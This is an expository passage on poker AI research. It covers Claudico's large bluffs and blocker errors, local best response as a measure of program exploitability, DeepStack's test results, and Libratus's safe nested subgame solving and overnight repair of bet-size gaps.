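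Even correct ranges do not guarantee a safe strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player secretly chooses first. If the solver assumes that this player picks each option a third of the time, every reply breaks even, so the solver may settle on always playing rock. If the first player notices, they can win by switching to paper. Ganzfried and Sandholm had no proof that poker was free of this problem, only good results against other programs.

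### Bluffs with the wrong cards

The river solver had another weakness, unrelated to translating bets. In the third hand that forum posters singled out, Claudico bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of around 1,700. The shared cards included three spades, and Claudico had a very weak hand with no spade.

Betting that much with such a weak hand was not necessarily a mistake. In a simplified game from *The Mathematics of Poker*, one player knows whether their hand will win. With a winning hand, that player should bet everything no matter how large the stacks are, even a million chips to win one. They must also bluff, or the opponent could safely fold to every big bet. For a bet of about 11 times the pot, equilibrium play in that game includes roughly 92 bluffs for every 100 winning hands.

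Choosing which weak hands to bluff with is difficult. A bluff of 19,000 into 1,700 breaks even if the human calls 8.2% of the time, so the result depends on a small number of very strong hands the human could hold. Ganzfried compares two worthless hands, the three and two of clubs and the three of spades with the two of clubs, on a board of the jack, ten and four of spades, the king of clubs and the queen of hearts. Neither can win if the human calls, but the three of spades is a blocker, because holding it reduces the number of ace-high and king-high flushes the human could have from 17 to 15.

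With such a large bet, this small difference is worth real money. Suppose the human calls only with those flushes, and just often enough for the bluff without a spade to break even. With the same bet and pot as in the match, the bluff with the three of spades would then earn 200 chips, or two big blinds, on average. That is 40 times what a strong professional aims to win per hand.

Claudico's solver could not make this distinction because it grouped hands by equity. Both holdings have almost no chance of winning at showdown, so they went into the same group and received the same strategy. In Ganzfried and Sandholm's example, the solver sorted 1,081 possible hands into only 38 groups for one player and 35 for the other. Adding bet sizes created more betting sequences, which lowered the limit on the number of groups and left the solver with less detail about cards. Libratus later avoided this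 problem by treating every hand separately on the turn and river.

The developers recognised the flaw during the match and removed the large bets from the solver. They kept the smaller ones because card removal matters less when the human will call with many kinds of hands. Polk agreed that making huge bets without paying proper attention to blockers was a significant weakness, and Brown later called the huge bets imbalanced.

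Kim, however, told Ganzfried after the match that the players had analysed the large bets and found that Claudico profited from them while it used them. This is consistent with the theory, since a bet can make money and still make less than it would with better-chosen bluffs. The stacks and bets were also unfamiliar to the humans. Les said that online matches normally start with 100 big blinds, half as many as in this match, and that people rarely make such bets because they are so hard to balance. A player facing an all-in bet of 19,750 into a pot of 500 needs to win more than 49% of the time to justify calling, but folding every time is also a mistake.

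Still, Kim's finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each called bet won or lost up to 20,000 chips, and a few lucky or unlucky cards could decide whether the total was positive. The players were also learning to catch these bluffs with their own blockers, so the bets might have become less profitable if Claudico had continued making them. Ganzfried, who believes even the best humans probably make too few huge bets, wrote that he was still curious how Claudico would have done if it had kept them.

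## What computed opponents found in the programs of 2013 to 2016

The professionals had to infer Claudico's weaknesses from the hands it played against them. A researcher who has a program's complete strategy can compute an opponent for it. In limit hold'em, that opponent can be a true best response, whose winnings equal the program's exploitability. Researchers could only compute a much cruder opponent for no-limit hold'em. Even so, in December 2016, a month before the Libratus match, one such opponent won thousands of mbb/hand from some of the strongest programs of the time. It won most of this with ordinary bet sizes.

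### Exact answers in limit hold'em

The obvious way to compute a best response is to visit every state of the game. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues estimated in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011) that visiting them all would take ten years, even at three billion states per second, and they reduced the time needed to compute a best response to about a day.

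The largest time saving came from organising the calculation around the shared cards and the bets, which both players can see. A program's actions can't depend on its opponent's hidden cards, but the old method still looked up the program's strategy separately for each of the up to 1,326 hands the opponent could hold. The researchers estimated that looking it up once and reusing the answer made the calculation about 110 times faster. They also saved time by sorting the hands by strength at each showdown and by treating situations that differ only in the names of the suits as one. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, which would take 76 days on one processor or just over a day on 72.

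They applied the method to the 2008 version of Polaris, which had beaten the Stoxpoker professionals. Polaris switched between five strategies named after colours. Orange was exploitable for 227 mbb/hand, Peach for 228, Pink for 235, Red for 257 and Green for 264. Pink was an ordinary approximate equilibrium. The developers had computed the others with altered payoffs. For Orange, they increased the payoff for every win by 7%, which encouraged aggressive play. They thought this made the strategy more exploitable but might help it against weak opponents. To their surprise, each altered strategy was slightly less exploitable than the ordinary strategy from an abstraction of the same size.

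### How local best response chooses an action

No-limit hold'em was far too large for the same calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead used local best response (LBR), a computed opponent that works out its next action only when it has to act. It plays ordinary hands against a program, and the result is its average winnings. Unlike a human player, it can look up how likely the program is to take each action with each possible hand.

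At the start of a hand, LBR assigns the same probability to every pair of cards that the program could hold, given LBR's own cards. Each time the program acts, LBR multiplies each pair's probability by the probability that the program would have acted this way with that pair, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Claudico's river solver also used this calculation, known as Bayes' rule. LBR gets the exact range because it uses the program's real strategy, whereas Claudico had to assume that the humans played as it would have.

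LBR then compares folding, calling and a fixed set of bets. It assumes that the program will either fold to a bet immediately or call, and that nobody will bet again before the showdown. Folding counts as zero. If there are P chips in the pot and calling costs c, a call is worth

w × P − (1 − w) × c

where w is LBR's chance of winning against the program's range, averaged over all the shared cards still to come. Raising by a further a chips is worth

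f × P + (1 − f) × [w′ × (P + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)]

where f is the probability that the program folds and w′ is LBR's chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. LBR chooses whichever action has the highest value.

In an example with invented numbers, the pot on the river is 1,000 chips and each player has 5,000 left. The program is equally likely to have a strong, medium or weak hand. It checks, which it always does with medium and weak hands but only half the time with strong ones. LBR updates its estimate of the program's range to 20% strong, 40% medium and 40% weak. LBR has a hand that beats the medium and weak hands.

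The program's abstraction contains only a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet. The program calls a pot-sized bet with all its strong and medium hands, and it calls an all-in bet with all its strong hands and a quarter of its medium ones. It treats a bet of 2,000 as pot-sized.

| LBR's action | Program folds | LBR wins if not folded | Value in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | – | 80% | 800 |
| Bet 1,000 | 40% | 67% | 1,000 |
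| Bet 2,000 | 40% | 67% | 1,200 |
| Bet 5,000 | 70% | 33% | 300 |

LBR bets 2,000. It needs no information about how the program rounds bets, because the misreading shows up in the program's folding probabilities. If the researchers had let it bet only the pot or all-in, it would have bet 1,000 and missed this weakness.

### Why LBR gives only a lower bound

LBR sees only its own cards and makes only legal bets, so it can't win more on average than the best opponent the program could face. Its true average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability, and the measured figure differs from that average only by luck. A small win or a loss is much less informative, because the program may be hard to exploit or LBR may have played badly.

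LBR plays badly in some situations. Lisý and Bowling tried it against a player who always calls. The best response is to wait for the river and go all-in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. Half of all hands meet that condition, and they win three times in four, so with stacks of 200 big blinds the average profit is 50 big blinds a hand. LBR won only 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet from the start, because it went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, even if later cards might lower that chance. When the researchers made it check or call until the turn, it won 49.

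The failure was worse against Full Cards, a program that Lisý and Bowling used to separate the effects of the two kinds of abstraction. Full Cards did not group hands, but its abstraction contained only pot-sized and all-in bets, and it played with 100 big blinds instead of 200. A true best response limited to those bet sizes wins 90 mbb/hand against it. LBR, with the same sizes, lost 536 ± 87 mbb/hand, probably because it assumes that betting will stop. It calls with hands that are worth calling only if no one bets again before the showdown, and then it faces another bet.

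Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues later made a similar criticism in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). In a no-limit game with four actions, LBR won 99% of the maximum possible against a player who always called, which is the behaviour LBR assumes, but only 65% against a player who acted at random. Bowling, who had helped invent LBR, co-wrote the paper.

### Four competition programs

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Two were the University of Alberta's Hyperborean programs from 2013 and 2014. The others were Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in 2016. All four played precomputed solutions of an abstraction. The researchers also approached the team behind the 2016 winner, Brown and Sandholm's Baby Tartanian8, but only the Slumbot and Act1 teams could take part before the paper's deadline.

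In the most detailed setting, LBR could choose from 56 bet sizes. One was all-in, and the other 55 ran from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot, each 15% larger than the one before. In some settings LBR chose freely in every round, and in others it had to check or call until the turn. Each result comes from 50,000 deals that both sides played from both seats. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/hand with 95% confidence intervals.

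| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only, every round | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| 56 sizes, every round | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, turn and river | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| Program's own sizes, turn and river | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
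| 56 sizes, turn and river | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

When LBR could choose from 56 bet sizes on the last two rounds, it won between about 3,300 and 5,060 mbb/hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 750, so all four programs would have done far better by always folding against an opponent who knew their strategies. In limit hold'em, by contrast, a best response to Polaris's strategies won only about a third of what a player loses by always folding.

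The competition results had not revealed these leaks. Slumbot lost to Baby Tartanian8 by only 12 mbb/hand, and Act1 lost an average of 17 mbb/hand to the two programs above it. The four programs could all have huge leaks and still play each other closely, because none of them searched for leaks in its opponents' play.

The second and last rows also show how much LBR's own limitations affected its results. LBR won 619 from the 2013 Hyperborean when it could bet from the start, and eight times as much when it couldn't bet until the turn. Lisý and Bowling explain that when LBR could bet earlier, it bet too much before the later cards were known, or made the program fold before much money was in the pot. Giving LBR more options could therefore reduce its winnings, which would never happen with a true best response.

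### Card grouping or bet sizes?

When LBR bets a size that is in the program's abstraction, the program does not need to translate the bet, so LBR's winnings must come from some other error. Lisý and Bowling attribute them to card grouping, because programs of this kind had generally been solved quite accurately within their abstractions. Against the 2013 Hyperborean, LBR won 4,743 with the program's own bet sizes, and the full set of 56 sizes added only 319. Against the 2014 version, the extra sizes added nothing.

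The evidence for Slumbot and Act1 is less direct, because the researchers did not know exactly which bet sizes were on each program's list. They assumed that both lists included pot-sized and all-in bets, as nearly all programs' lists did. With only those two sizes, LBR won more from Slumbot than it did with 56 sizes. Against Act1 it won 2,597, about four-fifths of its best result.

A simple example shows how card grouping could lead to such large losses. Suppose a program folds to pot-sized bets half the time overall, which is the correct rate in the simplest bluffing situations. But its abstraction does not distinguish two kinds of board, and it folds 70% of the time on one and 30% on the other. LBR can calculate the folding rate on each. On the first kind of board, a pot-sized bluff wins an average of 0.4 times the pot. On the second, LBR can stop bluffing and bet its good hands, which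 get called more often than they should. A human who counted folds across all boards would find a rate of 50% and miss the weakness.

However, removing card grouping did not solve the problem. Computing Full Cards took about 14 processor-years and nearly two terabytes of storage, which left room for only two bet sizes. When LBR used 56 sizes on the turn and river, it won 2,403 mbb/hand, give or take 87. In that test, the program treated each bet as the nearest of its own sizes. Random translation reduced the loss only to 1,981, give or take 224. LBR still won 1,849 when its only bets were the minimum, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in.

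So a program with a short enough list of bet sizes could lose heavily to an unusual bet size, even if its card play was excellent. LBR gained little from extra sizes against the Hyperborean programs, but that does not show that their translation errors were small. LBR can make only one bet at a time, so if an ordinary bet already wins a great deal, an unusual one adds to LBR's winnings only if it wins even more.

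LBR was also poorly suited to finding errors that grow during a hand, as Claudico's errors about the size of the pot did. A human could make an awkward raise on the flop with a plan for the turn, but LBR looks only one action ahead. It did best in settings that barred it from betting before the turn.

This suggests that the professionals who concentrated on bet sizes were working on a real weakness but probably not the largest one. Ordinary bets were enough to win most of what a program like Hyperborean could lose. But card grouping is harder for a person to exploit, because the player would have to learn which particular boards the program misplays. With an unusual bet size, a player can use it on many different boards and see whether the program reacts badly.

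There are too many boards to learn this by counting. Even if flops that differ only by a swap of suits count as one, there are 1,755 different flops. Each of Claudico's opponents played 20,000 hands, so he would have seen each flop about 11 times on average if every hand had reached the flop. The turn and river divide those hands further. A good player could still notice a pattern that applied to a whole class of boards, but not most of the individual errors that LBR could detect.

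### Comparing LBR with the professionals

The professionals won about 92 mbb/hand from Claudico. LBR won least from Act1, but its best result against that program was still 36 times as large. This ratio does not measure what share of Claudico's weaknesses the professionals found.

Claudico was not among the programs tested. Schmid places it in the same abstraction-based family, so it probably had card-grouping leaks too. But it solved the river during play, and the river was one of the two rounds on which LBR made its bets. Claudico's river solver also had weaknesses, and these results don't show whether LBR would have won more or less against it than against the programs tested.

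LBR also used the program's exact probabilities, which the professionals did not know. Its result therefore sets a minimum only for what an opponent who knew those probabilities could win.

Unlike LBR, however, the professionals could plan several bets ahead, wait for a better moment and change their approach when something stopped working. LBR may therefore miss some leaks that people can exploit.

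### DeepStack's test

DeepStack, a program built mainly at the University of Alberta, was designed to avoid both kinds of leak. Each time it had to act, it solved a small part of the game starting from the actual pot and cards, rather than relying on a strategy precomputed for the whole game. It used neural networks to estimate the value of play beyond that part. It also tracked its own range and how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand, which it could do without rounding the opponent's bet to a size it already knew. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) reported in *DeepStack* that it beat a group of professionals, and they also tested it with LBR.

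LBR lost in all four settings.

| LBR's options | Result against DeepStack (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| Fold or call only, every round | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, turn and river | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 sizes, turn and river | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 sizes, flop only | −602 ± 214 |

The developers added the flop setting because DeepStack relied most heavily on its neural networks there. In the same setting, LBR won 983 mbb/hand from the 2014 Hyperborean, 1,227 from Slumbot and 847 from Act1. The developers also varied the number of bet sizes that DeepStack considered for its own next action, and LBR lost between 383 and 479 mbb/hand each time.

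These losses do not show that DeepStack was close to unexploitable, because LBR had also lost to Full Cards, by 424 and 536, in the settings without unusual bet sizes, and Full Cards was exploitable for at least 2,403. The last two rows are better evidence of DeepStack's strength, because LBR found no weaknesses in it with the settings that had exposed Full Cards. DeepStack therefore lacked the large, easily reached weaknesses of the earlier programs, though it could still have had weaknesses that take several actions to exploit. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding any flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

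DeepStack's developers proved that their method can come as close as desired to equilibrium, given accurate enough value estimates and enough computation. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes when it looked ahead, and the developers acknowledge that the proof does not cover this version.

### Exploitability or head-to-head wins?

The DeepStack and Libratus teams disagreed about what counted as evidence of a strong program. Moravčík and colleagues argued that matches between programs are a poor measure of how close a strategy is to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option a third of the time will tie on average with one who nearly always plays rock, even though the second player is extremely easy to beat.

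They also compared Act1 with Slumbot. The two were statistically indistinguishable when they played each other, but Act1 was 1,300 mbb/hand less exploitable according to LBR. The measured gap was about 1,420 when LBR used pot-sized and all-in bets on the last two rounds, but only about 460 when it used 56 bet sizes. Both programs' figures are also lower bounds, so the true difference could be larger, smaller or in the other direction.

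Limit hold'em provides better examples because its exploitability figures are exact. The program PULPO won the 2010 competition's event for the highest total winnings against all the other entrants. It was exploitable for 399 mbb/hand, nearly three times as much as the least exploitable program that Johanson and colleagues measured that year.

Brown and Sandholm put more weight on results against strong opponents. In their paper on Libratus, they pointed out that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs, while Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 mbb/hand. Carnegie Mellon University also said in its announcement that DeepStack had not been tested against other programs. In *Science AMA Series*, Sandholm and Brown (2017) wrote that they had again offered a match between DeepStack and Baby Tartanian8 that December, and that the DeepStack team had refused. They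 saw no indication that DeepStack was even the second-best program.

The DeepStack and Libratus teams each lacked the kind of evidence the other preferred. DeepStack had no published result against a leading program, and Brown and Sandholm reported exploitability for Libratus's methods only in small versions of poker, where they could calculate it exactly. Baby Tartanian8 had not faced LBR either. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable because its developers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's limit on disk space.

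Wins over other programs have to be interpreted carefully, because a change that improves those results can also give a professional more weaknesses to find. Brown and Sandholm tested the strategy that Libratus computed before its match, without the solving it did during play. It lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand. When they removed actions that the strategy took only rarely, it won by 18 ± 21. The intervals overlap, but Brown and Sandholm say that this adjustment generally helps against opponents that do not adapt. They also say that it makes a program more predictable and therefore more exploitable.

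Neither measure is enough to predict how a program will do against people who search for leaks. Claudico's predecessor had won the 2014 competition, but people still beat Claudico. LBR's figures can't be converted into a human win rate because they depend on knowledge that people do not have. The DeepStack team's test is more relevant to whether a leak exists, while the Libratus team's test is more relevant to how well a program plays against opponents who aren't looking for one.

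Later researchers have continued to use both computed opponents and head-to-head play. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a set of benchmarks for poker programs, includes LBR, a learned opponent and head-to-head play as separate tests. Lisý and Sandholm, who had been on opposite sides, later worked with Kubíček on a program that learns its own bet sizes. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), they measured exploitability in small games and reported that the program was about as strong as the latest version of Slumbot in full no-limit hold'em.

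Timbers and colleagues pointed out that exploitability also does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one brilliant line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. The researchers proposed training an opponent against each program and measuring how much training it needs before it starts to win.

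## How Libratus answered unusual bets, during play and overnight

Libratus handled bet sizes missing from its abstraction in two ways. From the turn onward, it added the opponent's exact bet to its model of the hand and computed a new strategy while the opponent waited. Before the turn, it usually rounded the bet to a size in the abstraction, as Claudico had, but between sessions a supercomputer calculated responses to some of the sizes the professionals had been using. Both methods relied on the blueprint, the strategy for the whole game that Brown and Sandholm computed before the match.

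### Computing the blueprint

The blueprint was a strategy for a simplified version of the game with about 10^12 decision points, according to Brown and Sandholm's short 2017 paper *Libratus*. The developers put most of the detail into the first two betting rounds, where the simplified game treated every hand separately and included many bet sizes. It was much coarser on the turn and river. Libratus never played the blueprint's strategy for those two rounds and used it only to estimate what each hand was worth.

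Most of the bet sizes in the abstraction were simple fractions or multiples of the pot that earlier programs had often used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. An optimisation algorithm chose some of the sizes for the first few actions. The abstraction gave the opponent more sizes than it gave Libratus, because only the opponent's bets need rounding. But the professionals had no reason to bet the same amounts as earlier programs.

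The program computed the blueprint by playing simulated hands against itself. At each decision, it tracked the regret for every action, a running total of how much more that action would have won than the program's current strategy. Suppose it is choosing equally among three actions, and folding would lose 100 chips, calling would win 50 and raising would win 20. Its average result is a loss of 10, so it adds 60 to the regret for calling and 30 to the regret for raising, and subtracts 90 from the regret for folding. Under the most common rule, it then chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals, so it now calls two-thirds of the time and raises one-third of the time.

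Over many simulated hands, the average of these changing strategies improves and, in theory, approaches an equilibrium of the abstraction. Libratus often skipped actions whose regret was already very negative, which made the computation about three times faster. The blueprint still took about six million core-hours, somewhat less than Cepheus needed for the limit game.

### Why the turn cannot be solved by itself

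When a hand reached the turn, Libratus could use a far more detailed model of the rest of the hand, called the subgame. Unlike in a chess endgame, the best way to play a poker subgame depends on what the players could have won in other parts of the game.

Brown and Sandholm (2017) demonstrate this with a coin game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Player A sees how a coin has landed, then either sells it or plays. Selling earns A 50 cents if the coin is heads and costs A 50 cents if it is tails. If A plays, player B guesses how the coin landed, winning a dollar from A if right and paying A a dollar if wrong.

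B should guess heads a quarter of the time. On average, playing then earns A 50 cents with heads and loses A 50 cents with tails, the same as selling, and A breaks even overall. If the two selling prices were swapped, B should guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the rules for guessing would be the same.

Suppose B starts with a poor blueprint in which A plays three-quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. In this blueprint, B guesses heads half the time, tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits a dollar. B wants to improve on this strategy once A has chosen to play.

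Claudico's river solver would have assumed that A had followed the blueprint. On that assumption, the coin is heads 60% of the time, so B should always guess heads. But A can respond by selling every heads and playing every tails. Solving a subgame on this assumption is known as unsafe subgame solving because it can produce a worse strategy than the blueprint.

A safe method uses what Brown and Sandholm call an augmented subgame, where A sees the coin and then either enters the guessing game or takes a fixed payoff. The payoff is the most A could have won with that coin against B's blueprint, which is nothing for heads and 50 cents for tails. Always guessing heads no longer works, because A would enter with every tails and win a dollar instead of 50 cents. B has to find a strategy that makes neither coin worth more than its payoff. One version, Maxmargin, lowers the value of each coin as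 far below its payoff as it can, and has B guess heads 62.5% of the time.

| B's strategy after A plays | The most A can win per game |
|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50 cents |
| Unsafe solving: always guess heads | 75 cents |
| Safe solving: guess heads 62.5% of the time | 37.5 cents |
| Equilibrium: guess heads 25% of the time | 0 |

The safe method improves on the blueprint but does not reach equilibrium, because it uses the wrong payoffs. In equilibrium, playing is worth 50 cents with heads and minus 50 cents with tails. If B used those figures instead, B could keep both coins within their limits only by guessing heads exactly a quarter of the time.

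So a solver can find a good strategy without knowing one beforehand, as long as it has good estimates of what each hand should be worth. Brown and Sandholm proved more generally that if every estimate is off by at most a given amount, the resulting exploitability is at most twice that amount above the lowest that any change to the subgames could achieve.

They also had some evidence that a rough abstraction can give good estimates. In a two-round form of hold'em, they solved an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game. In the better seat, perfect play wins 37 mbb/hand, but the strategy from the abstraction lost 21 to a perfect opponent. Still, the abstraction estimated the value of that seat at 35. That figure is an average over all hands, so errors on individual hands could cancel out, and the method needs a good estimate for each hand.

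Earlier safe methods set the payoffs to the most an opponent could win against the blueprint, as in the coin example. This guarantees a result no worse than the blueprint but tends to make the program too cautious. Libratus instead used the blueprint's own estimates, which gave up the strict guarantee, though there was still a proven limit on how much worse the result could be.

### Making an unusual bet worth no more than a usual one

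In poker, the opponent's private cards take the place of the coin. The solver deals the opponent a random hand, and deals Libratus a hand according to how Libratus would have played up to that point. The opponent then enters the subgame or takes the payoff for that hand. This method requires only Libratus's own strategy, which the program already has, whereas Claudico's solver also needed an estimate of the human's strategy.

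When the opponent made an unusual bet, Libratus started the subgame just after that bet. It set each hand's payoff to the value of the best listed action the opponent could have taken instead. Suppose the pot is 1,000 chips, and the listed actions are a check, a bet of 500 and a bet of 1,000. The table gives invented values for three hands the opponent could hold.

| Opponent's hand | Check | Bet 500 | Bet 1,000 | Payoff for not entering |
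|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 900 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Medium | 500 | 550 | 400 | 550 |
| Weak | 50 | 100 | 150 | 150 |

The opponent bets 750. If Libratus folds too often, betting the weak hand is worth more than 150, and if it calls too often, betting the strong hand is worth more than 1,400. The solver looks for a response that keeps all three hands at or below their payoffs, so that the opponent gains nothing by betting 750 instead of a listed amount.

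This works only if the listed actions include something close to the opponent's best choice. If the best bet is 750 and the blueprint has nothing nearly as good, the payoffs are too low, and no response can hold every one of the opponent's hands to them. Brown and Sandholm found that a small number of near-optimal sizes was generally enough.

If the opponent bet again, Libratus solved again, using its latest strategy in place of the blueprint. The developers call the method nested because of this repetition. In practice, Libratus solved a new subgame after every bet its opponent made on the turn or river, whether or not the size was on its list. It used 50 nodes of a supercomputer for each game. Brown told Pempus that starting on the turn took about 1,000 times more computation than Claudico's approach, partly because almost 50 river cards could follow.

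Safe solving also let Libratus defend less closely against hands that its opponent should already have folded. Brown and Sandholm's example is a seven and a two of different suits, which a player should fold immediately. Earlier methods kept such a hand from becoming worth more in the subgame, even at the expense of defending against better hands. Libratus let the hand's value rise by the amount the opponent must have given up by not folding it. A professional who played a bad hand to confuse the program could therefore win a little more with it later, but in theory not enough to make up for the original mistake.

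When a hand first reached the turn, Libratus solved the subgame with the unsafe method, which often works well and requires less preparation. Here it assumed that the human had played the earlier rounds as the blueprint would, so a player with an unusual preflop strategy could still have misled it. It used the safe method for every later solution in the hand.

Libratus could also solve during play before the turn, but only when no more bets or raises were possible. This might have prevented one of Claudico's two bad folds, with an ace and a four before the flop. If calling would have put both players all-in, Libratus would have computed its answer from the real pot.

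### Changing its own bet sizes

Solving during play also let Libratus vary its own bets. When it first solved a subgame in a hand, it raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random percentage between 0 and 8% and used the new sizes for the rest of the hand. A planned bet of 1,000 chips could be anything from 920 to 1,080.

Sandholm (2017) writes in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that Libratus was difficult to play against because its bet sizes changed after every hand. These changes hardly affect the correct response to any single bet. In a 1,000-chip pot, the break-even folding rate stays between about 48% and 52%. The changes probably mainly hindered the professionals' analysis between sessions, because they could not simply collect every hand in which Libratus had bet a particular amount.

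### How much nested solving helped

Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit in a small version of hold'em that ends after the flop. A player can bet half the pot, three-quarters of the pot or the full pot, with one bet allowed before the flop and three on the flop. The researchers removed the three-quarter bet from one player's abstraction but let the opponent use it. Neither player grouped hands, so card abstraction could not affect the result, and the game was small enough to compute exploitability exactly.

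| Response to the missing bet size | Exploitability (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| Action translation | 1,465 |
| Unsafe nested solving | 148 |
| Safe nested solving, starting before the bet | 149 |
| Safe nested solving, starting after the bet | 119 |

The translation rule was the pseudo-harmonic mapping that Claudico had used. It treats a bet of three-quarters of the pot as half the pot about 43% of the time and as the full pot otherwise. Missing just one size between two known ones made this player exploitable for 1,465 mbb/hand. Local best response had won little extra from unusual sizes against the Hyperborean programs, but it planned only one action ahead. This test let the opponent plan the whole hand, and the loss from translation was much larger.

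Nested solving cut exploitability by roughly 90%. Exploitability was 148 with the unsafe method and 119 with the safe one, but the two methods also started from different points, so the gap alone doesn't show a benefit of safety. The unsafe method cannot start after a bet that is missing from the blueprint, because the blueprint gives no probability of making that bet with each hand. It has to start just before the bet and recompute the responses to every other action as well. When the safe method started from the same place, its exploitability was 149, no better than the unsafe method's.

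Other tests show more clearly why the developers wanted safety, since the unsafe method was sometimes excellent but unreliable. They solved three small poker games with hands grouped together, then used each method once, on the final round, to compute a more detailed strategy. Both players had the same two bet sizes, so translation played no part. In one game, the unsafe method raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/hand, while the safe method lowered it to 10. In another, the safe method lowered it from 91 to 23, and the unsafe method lowered it to 5.5.

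In full no-limit hold'em, the developers could only compare Libratus's results against another program, Baby Tartanian8. Libratus won by 59 ± 28 mbb/hand when it used only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 did not have to round, and by 63 when it could also use others. Baby Tartanian8 was probably very vulnerable to bets it had to round, but Libratus gained little or nothing from them because it did not choose its bets to exploit the rounding.

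### The rounding that remained before the turn

On the first two rounds, Libratus usually followed the blueprint and rounded bets that were missing from it. Brown and Sandholm did not expect solving during play to improve on the blueprint there, because so much play remained that the solver would have had to simplify it heavily, whereas the blueprint already treated every hand separately in those rounds. They relied on closely spaced bet sizes to keep rounding errors small.

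Brown gave Pempus the example of opening raises. The program had answers to opens of 2, 2.5 and 3 times the big blind. If a professional opened to 2.75, Libratus treated it as 3.

Rounding an open of 275 chips to 300 causes only a slight error at first. Against 275, the big blind must call 175 more for a final pot of 550, so it needs to win 31.8% of the time if there is no more betting, compared with 33.3% against 300. After a call, the strategy for the flop would assume a pot of 600 instead of 550. If both players then put in two-thirds of the pot, the error grows from 50 chips to about 117. Claudico's errors could keep growing until the river, but Libratus began solving on the turn. The rounding still had some effect there, because it also made the blueprint's estimates of each hand's value slightly wrong.

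Opening raises are so common that even a slight error in answering them can lose many chips. The professionals were the dealer in 60,000 of the match's 120,000 hands. If they had opened all of those hands with a size Libratus answered poorly, and gained ten chips each time, they would have won an extra 600,000 chips. That is 5 bb/100 over the whole match, as much as a strong professional aims to win altogether. The developers had not expected Libratus's weakness against certain opening sizes to matter much, but Brown later called it "a fairly substantial hole".

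### How the overnight repair chose bet sizes

Libratus's self-improver repaired these gaps. Each day, it pooled the bet sizes that the four professionals had used before the flop and ranked them by frequency of use and distance from the nearest size in the abstraction. It then selected three and computed an equilibrium answer to each. By the next morning, it had added to the blueprint the answers that had converged well enough.

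The example below uses invented figures and assumes that the program has responses to opens of 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 big blinds. The example multiplies frequency by distance, which is only one possible way to combine them.

| Opening size (bb) | Times used that day | Distance from nearest known size | Score | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 500 | 0.25 | 125 | Yes |
| 3.5 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | Yes |
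| 2.4 | 900 | 0.10 | 90 | Yes |
| 2.25 | 300 | 0.25 | 75 | No |
| 5 | 40 | 1.00 | 40 | No |
| 2.5 | 700 | 0 | 0 | No |

The most common unlisted opening size, 2.4 big blinds, ranks only third because it is close to 2.5, which is already listed. An open to five big blinds is the furthest from any listed size, but the players rarely use it.

Once Libratus had an answer to 2.75, it also used that answer for nearby sizes, so one repair reduced the error for a range of bets. A repair also affected later rankings. If all three answers in this example converged and the professionals repeated the same bets the next day, 2.25 would be only 0.15 from 2.4, which would now have its own answer. The score for 2.25 would fall from 75 to 45, though it would still rank first that night.

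The solver computed each answer much as it solved subgames during play. It added the new bet to the blueprint and worked out how the rest of the hand should go. The self-improver used 196 nodes of the supercomputer and about three million core-hours, half as many as the original blueprint took.

Brown and Sandholm chose three bet sizes because their hardware could usually repair Libratus's strategy against that many to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. That is longer than a night, and three million core-hours would keep all 28 cores of each node busy for about 23 days. So some of the work probably continued while the professionals were playing, unless the three million core-hours also include tests from before the match.

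### Answers with and without a sibling bet

To answer an open of 2.75, the solver needs an estimate of which hands the opponent would open to that size. Libratus had two ways to handle this.

In the more cautious version, the simulated opponent could open either to 2.75 or to a default size, which Brown and Sandholm call a sibling. The opponent could divide its strong and weak hands between the two sizes, and the solver had to find a response that would hold up against the best such division.

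The riskier version let the opponent raise only to 2.75, so the solver computed its response as if this size came with all the hands worth raising. If a professional actually opened to 2.75 with strong hands and to 2.5 with weaker ones, that response would allow for too many weak hands, and Libratus would call 2.75 too often.

Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this version could be considered exploitative. To limit the risk, Libratus used it only if the opponent actually used the new size most of the time. That condition would fit a player who opens to the same size with every hand. Brown and Sandholm think humans can manage only one or two bet sizes at once.

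### What Libratus did not learn about its opponents

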